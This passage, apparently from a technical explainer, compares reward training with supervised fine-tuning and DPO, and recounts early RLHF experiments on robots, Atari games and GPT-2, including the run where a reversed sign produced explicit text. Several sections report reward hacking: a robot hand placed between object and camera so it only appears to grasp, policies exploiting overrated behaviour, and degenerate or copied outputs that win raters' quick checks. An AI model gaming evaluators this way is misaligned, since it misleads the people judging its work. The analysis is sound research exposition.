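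A penalty in reward training is only a low or negative score, though the term can make reward training sound like supervised learning. Giving correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0 produces the same average update as giving them 0 and −1, because only the difference from the average matters. A reward of −1 leads the algorithm to make the sampled answer less probable but, unlike a demonstration, does not specify which answer should replace it.

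### Writing one method as the other

Despite these differences, one can write supervised fine-tuning as a kind of reward training. If the reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration B exactly and 0 for anything else, the average reward is p_B and the update is −0.10, +0.25 and −0.15. This is the supervised update multiplied by p_B = 0.5, so dividing the reward by p_B makes the two updates identical. Liang and colleagues prove a similar result for a classifier with several correct answers. In the part of the model that separates right answers from wrong ones, the reward update is the supervised update multiplied by the probability of being right.

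For a long answer, that factor makes the equivalence useless in practice. If a demonstration has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^−30. A policy gradient algorithm would almost never sample it, whereas supervised learning computes its loss directly from the probabilities of the given tokens.

Reward training with a KL penalty likewise has a target, the optimal distribution derived above. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) show that the training objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from the policy to that distribution. Maximising the objective therefore means matching a target that the scores and the reference model define implicitly. Supervised fine-tuning also minimises a KL divergence to its target distribution, but in the opposite direction. As Lambert explains, supervised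 fine-tuning averages over samples from the target, while reward training averages over samples from the policy.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It is based on the formula for the optimal policy, and its derivation takes three steps.

1. Solve the formula for the score: r_i = β log(p_i / ref_i) + β log Z. Any policy thus has an implied score for each answer, based on how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the reference model.
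2. Put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. It uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term β log Z, which is impractical to compute for a real model, cancels.
3. Take minus the logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice, as for a reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log(p_chosen / ref_chosen) − β log(p_rejected / ref_rejected))

This is a supervised loss on the comparisons, and training adjusts only the policy's parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains only implicitly, through the reference probabilities.

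The two routes give the same result in this example. In the policy for β = 1, the probability of A has risen from 0.2 to 0.57 and that of B has fallen from 0.5 to 0.36. The implied score difference is ln(0.57/0.2) − ln(0.36/0.5) = 1.39 = ln 4, so the policy predicts that A beats B 80% of the time, as the reward model did. With three separate logits and β = 1, DPO repeats the earlier fit exactly, with the changes in the logits in place of the scores. The 31 comparisons push these changes by the same amounts, and they stop at ln 12, ln 3 and 0, apart from a constant added to all three.

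Unanimous comparisons are also a problem for DPO, and β does not stop the two probabilities from moving ever further apart. With a separate reward model, developers can limit the scores first and then apply the KL penalty in full.

### Why the longer route often works better

DPO gives the same result in theory, so a separate reward model seems unnecessary. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the results are the same whenever the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scores and training finds the exact optimum of each objective. They add that a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons used to train it. Using it to score new samples doesn't create any new information either.

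Their experiments nevertheless found a clear advantage for training a reward model first. They trained language models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the public comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project. One group of policies learned directly from the comparisons with DPO. For the other group, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post generated by the current policy. The best and worst summaries became a new pair for DPO. Both groups used the same loss and settings, so differences between algorithms could not explain the advantage.

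GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by people. In a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the smaller model won 26.2% of these comparisons after supervised fine-tuning, 49.7% after DPO and 52.2% after a second pass of DPO over the same data. Training on the newly ranked samples instead, which required no new human judgements, gave a win rate of 56.1% when it began from the supervised model and 59.3% when it began from the DPO policy.

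Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. Both methods used the same kind of restraint by the reference model, so weaker restraint could not explain all of it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for new samples barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples simply make optimisation easier. The advantage remained when all the original comparisons came from a single policy, so it did not depend on training the reward model on more varied text.

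The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only has to learn a fairly simple rule for recognising good summaries. Reinforcement learning then searches among policies that do well by such a rule, whereas DPO has to search among all policies using the same limited data. In support of this, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

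If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. Training on new samples raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. They also tried replacing preferences with a measure of word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A model could judge well by this measure only if it knew the reference, and then it could write it out. Training on new samples gave an overlap of 0.352, compared with 0.354 for DPO.

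Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one form of this explanation. They agree that the implied scores of a DPO-trained model often rank answers less accurately than a separate reward model does, but they don't think this is because the DPO-trained model must also learn to write good answers. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implied scores were right on 99.3% of unseen pairs, against 98.0% for the separate reward model, although the DPO-trained model could not produce a single correct route. It could score routes it couldn't produce because the implied score measures only the relative change in an answer's probability. At β = 1, raising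 that probability from 10^−20 to 10^−19 adds 2.3 to the answer's score, but the model will still almost never write it.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how sensitive each score is to wording. A separate reward model scores the hidden state, which tends to be similar for two paraphrases. An implied score depends on the probabilities of the answer's specific tokens, so raising it for one answer does not necessarily raise it for a paraphrase. In their tests on six language models, implied scores did worse than separate reward models on paraphrased and translated answers, but about as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

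This account could also fit the word-overlap test, since sensitivity to exact wording does no harm when the measure counts matching words. Both explanations may be partly right. The Hamiltonian task shows that a model can learn to judge without learning to write, but not how much data each skill requires for summaries. Swamy and colleagues' evidence comes from one task, with models that are small by current standards.

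### Forgetting and generalisation

Other recent studies compare the two kinds of training by how much they weaken a model's existing abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on one kind of task lowered scores on general capabilities, such as following instructions, by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks. Reward training improved performance on the target task without noticeable losses on the others. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar or higher scores on the target task only with much larger losses on the other tasks. The rewards came from automatic checks of correctness, so the results do not measure the harm an inaccurate reward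 model can do.

The KL penalty doesn't seem to explain this advantage. Chen and colleagues found that removing it usually made little difference, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same advantage without using one. They then separated two other possible causes: training on the model's own samples, and learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. On science questions, they compared four methods covering every combination of the two. Whether or not they learned from wrong answers, the methods that used the model's own samples forgot little, and those that used other models' answers forgot more.

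The three answers help to explain this. Suppose A and B are correct and C is wrong. If the policy samples its own answers and learns to reproduce only the correct ones, its probabilities become 0.29, 0.71 and 0, which keeps the original ratio between A and B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that give only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. Training on demonstrations that always give A would move the probabilities to 1, 0 and 0, which is just as correct but much further from the starting policy. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well for both kinds of training.

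If distance is what matters, supervised fine-tuning on better-chosen targets should also cause little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this with a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of another. When they used the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour as targets, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reward training. Chen and colleagues found a method for language models that takes less computation. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model generated afresh at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, though using answers generated only once, before training, was not enough.

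Liang and colleagues show how even perfect demonstrations can cause errors. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a writer may favour one of them. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the policy this preference, and in their simplified model the change can spread to other prompts and turn right answers into wrong ones. A reward for correctness gives all three forms the same score, so reward training with exact updates doesn't create a preference among them if the starting policy has none.

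A related claim, from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, is that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that whether supervised fine-tuning generalises depends on how it is done. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at some other tasks. After eight passes, it had also improved on graduate-level science questions, from 44.1% to 63.3%, and on programming, from 37.5% to 55.1%. Training on lower-quality solutions made it worse at both science and programming, and weaker models gained little or nothing. The long solutions also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

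Ren and colleagues showed that supervised fine-tuning can generalise, but they did not train a matching model with rewards, so their results do not show that it generalises as well as reward training. They also trained only on solutions whose final answers a program had confirmed, and that check could have served as a reward.

### Learning only from wrong answers

Reward training can improve a policy without ever reinforcing a correct answer, because it can lower the probability of wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained one version only on the model's correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another only on its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and the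 percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |

Training on wrong answers alone scored within a point of PPO on the model's first attempt at a question. It also preserved the variety in the model's answers, which helps over many attempts and which training on correct answers alone reduced.

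The update formula explains both results. If the policy writes C and receives −1, the logits change by +0.2 for A, +0.5 for B and −0.7 for C. The logits of the other answers rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so penalising a wrong answer leaves the choice among the alternatives to what the model has already learned. If the policy writes B and receives +1, the logits of all the other answers fall, including that of A, which may be just as correct.

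The method depends on that knowledge. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that in domains where the model was weak to begin with, training on wrong answers alone brought no noticeable improvement, and training on correct answers alone worked better.

Supervised methods can also learn from wrong answers. *NFT* (2025) treats the current policy as a mixture of two distributions, one over correct answers and the other over wrong ones. The mixture is known, so making an answer more probable in the wrong part makes it less probable in the correct part. A standard supervised loss on wrong answers can therefore train the model to avoid them. In *ReNIO* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher model's judgements of the student's own attempts. Using only the incorrect attempts gave better results in mathematics than using only the correct ones.

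Training a model to reproduce wrong solutions can help when correct ones are scarce. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 512 correct worked solutions averaged 20.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding five incorrect solutions for every correct one raised this to 26.4%, even though the loss treated the incorrect solutions as targets too. Accuracy probably rose because a solution with a wrong final answer still contains many useful steps, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking a result. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

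## Simulated robots and Atari games in 2017

The examples so far had three fixed answers to one prompt. In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, the output was the continuous behaviour of a simulated robot moving its joints or a program playing an Atari video game. At each step, the policy received an observation, such as the last few frames of the game, and chose an action. Most of the tasks had a known scoring rule, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the policy so that they could measure how much of the true score it earned after learning only from comparisons.

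To hide the rule, the researchers blacked out the part of the screen that displays the score. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because an episode that stops whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

### Three processes at once

Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
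2. A program picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a rater chooses the clip in which better things happen.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the updated model supplies the policy's next rewards.

The reward model was a small network that gave a reward to every step. A clip's score was the sum of these rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a rater would choose the first. An Atari clip had 25 steps, so if the model gives 0.1 to each step of one clip and 0.02 to each step of another, the scores are 2.5 and 0.5, and the model predicts that the rater will choose the first clip 88% of the time.

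Summing the rewards of a clip's steps lets the model learn rewards for single steps from judgements of whole clips. When a rater prefers one clip to another, training raises the rewards of all the steps in the preferred clip equally and lowers those in the other. In a clip of Pong, a table tennis game, the rater's choice may depend only on the moment when the ball passes the opponent. Such moments occur mostly in preferred clips, while ordinary play occurs in both kinds. Over many comparisons, the increases and decreases for ordinary play largely cancel, and the model learns to give high rewards mainly to the moments that decide the rater's choice.

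Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks. Raters needed some time to understand the situation even in short clips, so Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time rose roughly in proportion to length.

### Practical additions

Raters could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The program stored a tie as half a win for each clip and dropped the pairs that raters could not compare. The loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie moves the scores closer together.

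To limit the effect of raters' mistakes on the scores, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. Half of the random answers would be right by chance, so this amounts to an error rate of 5%. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues made the same assumption in a 2018 follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and adjusted the predicted probability P to 0.9P + 0.05.

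This changes how much the model learns from an answer that contradicts its scores. Suppose it scores the rejected clip 6 points above the chosen one. The standard loss pushes the two scores towards the human's choice with a strength of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, while the adjusted loss pushes with a strength of only 0.04. Training therefore treats an extreme contradiction as probably a human mistake. The drawback is that a model that is confidently wrong also learns more slowly from corrections.

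Christiano and colleagues usually trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised rewards. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent raters the ones on which the three models' predictions differed most, since a comparison that all three already predict adds little to their training. This selection made the results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than choosing pairs at random and slowed down training.

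The rewards also needed normalising to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine their absolute level and reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to their scale. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a programmer's account of rebuilding the system, describes training runs that failed for a couple of months because rewards and pixel data were normalised incorrectly, even though the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout.

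### Results and costs

On eight robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. In other runs, a program replaced the raters and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later.

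Human comparisons were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, depending on the task. They did better than simulated comparisons on a task with a robot called Ant, apparently because raters had instructions to prefer an upright robot. However, each result with human raters comes from a single run, and for two of the robot tasks the rater was one of the paper's authors.

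The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In Pong and BeamRider, training on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to training on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, training on simulated comparisons never did as well as training on the true score. With human raters, the policy for Qbert did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in *Learning through human feedback* that the method "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout. That is harsher than the original paper, which reports Breakout scores of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

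In the racing game Enduro, learning from human raters worked better than learning from the true score. A policy that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

The method is most useful where no scoring rule exists. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy needed about 70 hours of simulated experience. Writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

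The same post describes a failure caused by the raters' errors. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reward this too. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25 and the raters' five hours of work about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they expected diminishing returns from further reducing the number of comparisons. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 of the policy's 50 million steps, or about 0.5 per cent.

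### Comparisons or true scores

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. To see how this choice affected the reward model itself, they replaced the people with a program that reported each clip's exact total reward, and trained the reward model to predict that total by minimising the squared error. Predicting comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact score contains more information than a choice between two clips.

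The likely reason is that the rewards varied widely in size. Suppose three clips have true rewards of 1, 2 and 100. Predicting 90 for the third adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for the first two adds only 2. Training therefore concentrates on the large rewards and may leave the small ones, which are all a beginner earns, in the wrong order. With comparisons, the gradient on each score from any one pair is at most 1 in size, so the order of the small rewards counts as much as the order of the large ones.

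On Atari, Christiano and colleagues clipped the rewards, so the model in effect predicted only whether a reward was positive, negative or zero, which removed the problem of scale. The two methods still gave quite different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better. Clipping would not have suited the robot tasks, where the relative sizes of the rewards matter.

A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a clip worth 10 gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 or one worth 100. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if other comparisons happen to link the clips worth 10 and 100 through clips of intermediate value. In the submarine game Seaquest, the comparisons did not capture how much more the policy could earn by bringing rescued divers to the surface than by shooting enemies,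 which was one reason it never learned to surface.

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare fitting scores with fitting the differences between scores for the same prompt. They assume that each score is the sum of a part the model can learn and a part that depends only on the prompt, as when a grader is more generous on some questions than on others. Subtracting one score from another cancels the part that depends only on the prompt. If that part is absent, subtraction has no such benefit and can make the estimates less precise when few pairs differ in a useful way, so neither method is better in general. In a test on language model answers, fitting differences led to better selections once each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers.

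This only partly explains the 2017 results, because the two clips in a pair generally began in different situations and so had no shared context for the subtraction to cancel.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes a method that suggests the problem on the robot tasks was the raw scale rather than absolute judgement itself. Raters give each clip a rating, such as bad, neutral or good. Training takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. Ranks have the same scale however large the rewards are.

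On six simulated robot tasks with simulated feedback, this method matched or beat three comparison-based methods that used the same number of labels. But the methods also differed in how they chose clips and when they asked for labels, so the loss may not account for the whole advantage. A rating also requires watching only one clip instead of two.

### Why early comparisons were not enough

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the same rally repeated endlessly.

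This is probably because an untrained policy moves at random and loses most points, so the early clips show many lost points and few won ones. A reward model can learn from them that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. If it gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, an endless rally earns the highest possible total, the same as winning every point. Leike, Martic and Legg also warn that in situations without feedback the reward model's output is a guess, and training moves the policy towards behaviour for which that guess is too high.

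New comparisons correct both errors. Once the policy exploits a behaviour that the reward model overrates, that behaviour appears in most of the new clips, raters reject it, and refitting the model lowers its reward. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robot comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest during training, at a gradually decreasing rate. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new behaviour had enough weight.

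More comparisons of old behaviour would not solve the problem, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show for language models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training finds the approximation that works best on the first policy's answers. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation would generally be better, even with unlimited old comparisons.

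New comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old ones. They multiply the loss on each comparison by how much more likely the policy has become to produce its two answers. If each answer is now twice as probable, the comparison counts four times as much. This improved policies for summarising and chat, but it cannot supply judgements on answers missing from the old data.

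### Adding demonstrations

A policy can learn from comparisons only about behaviour it already produces. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must do many things right before scoring, Ibarz and colleagues found that comparisons alone led to no progress, because nearly all the early clips were equally worthless.

The researchers therefore combined imitation with learning from preferences. The policy first learned to imitate an expert's recorded games, then trained against a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them simulated. It kept a supervised loss on the expert's actions throughout. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. It also surpassed human play in Pong and Enduro, which imitation could not have done, but in Enduro the demonstrations held the policy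 back because the expert played rather badly.

Human raters in these experiments made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Simulated errors at this rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because very few of its clips contain any reward, so each informative comparison matters more.

Some of the poor results came from raters whose goals differed from those of the game's designers. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters penalised dying, which doesn't reduce the score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball go past and getting an easy hit after the restart.

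### Freezing a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them and used each to train a new policy from scratch. This never worked significantly better than training the policy and reward model together, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the new policy had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. When comparisons continued during training, such drops were temporary.

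McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated this test on a simulated running robot. They varied how long the first policy trained while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the first policy but made its reward model worse at training a second one. Most of the comparisons came from good runs, and McKinney and colleagues suspect the model therefore gave poor guidance to an untrained policy. Fresh comparisons may keep a reward model accurate for the current policy without making it accurate everywhere.

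They also tested ensembles in a simple environment with two rooms, where the policy earns reward for staying in one of them. With a single reward model, many of the new policies did much worse than the original. Averaging five reward models eliminated these failures. A single network sometimes gave very high rewards to places that the comparisons had not covered, and averaging reduced those rewards.

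## GPT-2 in 2019 and the run with a reversed sign

Two years after the robot and Atari experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the policy continued a short book excerpt for 24 tokens, in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

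### Choosing the best of four

Raters saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best one. Reading an article takes much longer than reading one more summary, so showing four summaries makes better use of a rater's time than showing two. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but Ziegler and colleagues dropped it because good raters used the scale differently from one another and their ratings drifted as the policy changed. When most ratings were 7 or 8, careless raters could also get past quality control with simple strategies.

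The loss extends the Bradley-Terry model to four options. An output's probability of being picked is its strength, e^r, divided by the sum of all four strengths:

P(b is picked) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3))

loss = −log P(b is picked)

This is the softmax function applied to scores. Suppose a fourth answer, D, with a strength of 4, is added to A, B and C, which have strengths of 12, 3 and 1. The strengths add up to 20, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 60% of the time, D 20%, B 15% and C 5%. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.51. If the rater picks C, the loss is 3.0, and the training step pushes C's score up by 0.95 and pushes A's down by 0.60, D's by 0.20 and B's by 0.15.

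With two options, the formula becomes e^(r_0) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1)). This equals σ(r_0 − r_1), the Bradley-Terry formula, so the loss is the same pairwise loss as before.

The paper prints this loss without its minus sign. That must be a slip, because minimising the printed formula would make the raters' choices as improbable as possible. In the ten comparisons where A beat B by 8 to 2, training would start from equal scores and lower A's score relative to B's. It would never stop, because log P falls without limit as P approaches zero, and the predicted probability that B wins would approach 1. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels while keeping the correct loss would have a milder effect, because the score difference would settle at −ln 4 instead of ln 4. Stiennon and colleagues printed the two-option loss with its minus sign a year later.

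### Training on style

The reward model started from the language model and trained on each label once, as in most later systems. Ziegler and colleagues also tried using one network for both the reward model and the policy. This failed because the policy trained on two million outputs, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels and would have overfitted if it had repeated them often enough to match the policy's two million.

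The policy's reward was the score minus a KL penalty. In the style tasks, raters judged the style, and the penalty helped define the goal by keeping the text coherent and on topic. In a test that used an automatic sentiment classifier instead of raters, removing the penalty produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier scored as 99.97% likely to be positive.

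Training on 5,000 labels was enough for both styles, and using 20,000 brought no improvement. Raters preferred the 5,000-label policies' continuations to those of the same model without reward training for 88% of the excerpts when judging sentiment and 86% when judging descriptiveness. For 77% of the excerpts, they also preferred the happy-style policy's continuations to those of a policy rewarded by the sentiment classifier, which had been trained on Amazon reviews.

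### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels for summarisation over the course of training and refitted the reward model 19 times, so that it kept up with the policy's changing output. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. The table combines the copying rates with the results of a check in which the researchers themselves judged the accuracy of 30 summaries from each dataset. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019).

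| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Reward training | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reward training | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People (the reference summaries) | 1% | 3% | not judged | not judged |

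Raters preferred the copied summaries to the reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also preferred an even simpler method, always copying the first three sentences, to the trained policy for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy, but none about copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying. The models that paraphrased often introduced errors by swapping names or merging sentences.

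This does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that raters wanted to work fast and used copying as a quick check. Seeing that a sentence comes from the article is faster than checking a paraphrase, which requires reading the article carefully.

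The preference for copying may have been partly reasonable. Reddit posters wrote the reference summaries for their own posts, and one in the paper's random samples reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Stiennon and colleagues later found that their more closely supervised raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. When the researchers checked these judgements themselves, they generally agreed.

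The copying may also depend on details of the training run. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reimplementation that closely matched the original learning curves on the style tasks. In the one summarisation run it reports, the reward rose, but the copying was difficult to reproduce.

### How often people agreed

To measure agreement, Ziegler and colleagues took 100 queries from each of two tasks. Five raters had already answered these queries, and two of the paper's authors answered them too. The table shows how often two people picked the same output as the best of four.

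| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and raters, apparently because someone copied the wrong row.

Even the authors disagreed with one another on nearly two queries in five. The four outputs usually came from the same policy and were often similar, and a rater might have to choose between a summary with a factual error and one that left out the main point. On Reddit summaries, raters agreed with one another more often than with the authors, as they would if they shared a shortcut. This is weak evidence, because the estimates involving authors have a margin of error of 5 points either way.

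Ziegler and colleagues blamed poor labels for the disappointing summaries. Raters had to return labels within about half an hour to keep up with training, and problems with raters were often discovered only after a run had finished. The next project collected labels in large batches and trained its raters more closely.

### The reversed sign

Near the end of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues describe a code change that mistakenly reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The resulting model "optimized for negative sentiment while still regularizing towards natural language".

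OpenAI has not published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by two writers who go by Jai and Writer, suggests a plausible explanation: a single reversed variable affected both the KL term and the total reward. The signs would then have changed as follows:

1. The intended reward is r − β log(π/ρ), where π is the policy's probability for the output and ρ is the original model's.
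2. Reversing the KL term gives r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the policy for moving away from the original model.
3. Reversing the total gives −r − β log(π/ρ). The KL term has now changed sign twice and is a penalty again, but the score has changed sign only once.

The restored penalty kept the text fluent. Suppose the original model would write a particular string of gibberish once in a billion attempts. With β = 1, a policy that always wrote this string would incur a penalty of ln(10^9) = 20.7. If the bug had reversed only the total, the same policy would have received 20.7 as a bonus, and training would have favoured whatever text the original model was least likely to write. With both reversals, the penalty for gibberish was unchanged, so training pushed the policy towards low-scoring texts that GPT-2 might plausibly write.

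In the example with three answers, correct training at β = 1 reduces the probability of the worst answer, C, from 30% to 7%. With the score reversed, training divides each starting probability by the answer's strength instead of multiplying by it. C rises to 62%, and the best answer, A, falls from 20% to 3%.

For the sentiment task, raters were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. Whenever such text appeared among the four continuations, a rater who followed the instructions picked another, and the loss lowered the offensive one's score. Sexually explicit text therefore probably had some of the lowest scores of any fluent text, and reversing the sign gave it some of the highest rewards. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

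The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

The reward model had correctly learned what raters disliked, so the error was not in the reward model. A less accurate one would have made the reversed run less extreme.

### What the low scores describe

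A reward model fitted to pairs of outputs predicts which one the rater will reject as accurately as it predicts which one the rater will choose. If it identifies the preferred output in 75% of pairs, it also identifies the rejected one in 75%. Reversing the sign of every score turns one prediction into the other, because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d).

Despite this symmetry, the model's scores may distinguish bad text less finely than good text. When labelers pick the best of four continuations, they leave the other three unranked, so a dull continuation and an obscene one can receive the same label. The model can learn that the obscene one is worse only from other choices, where labelers sometimes pick dull text but never obscene text.

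In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scores generally varied more among positive words than among negative ones. The researchers suggest that asking raters which response is better, rather than which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad outputs.

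The models also differed in what they scored lowest. For one small model it was mostly slurs and words about violence, and for another from the same developer it was mostly fragments of computer code. Reversing the sign would push a policy trained with the first model towards hateful language and one trained with the second towards broken code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because those words had often appeared in rejected answers. A word can therefore score very low even if no rater meant to condemn it.

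### The same mistake in supervised training

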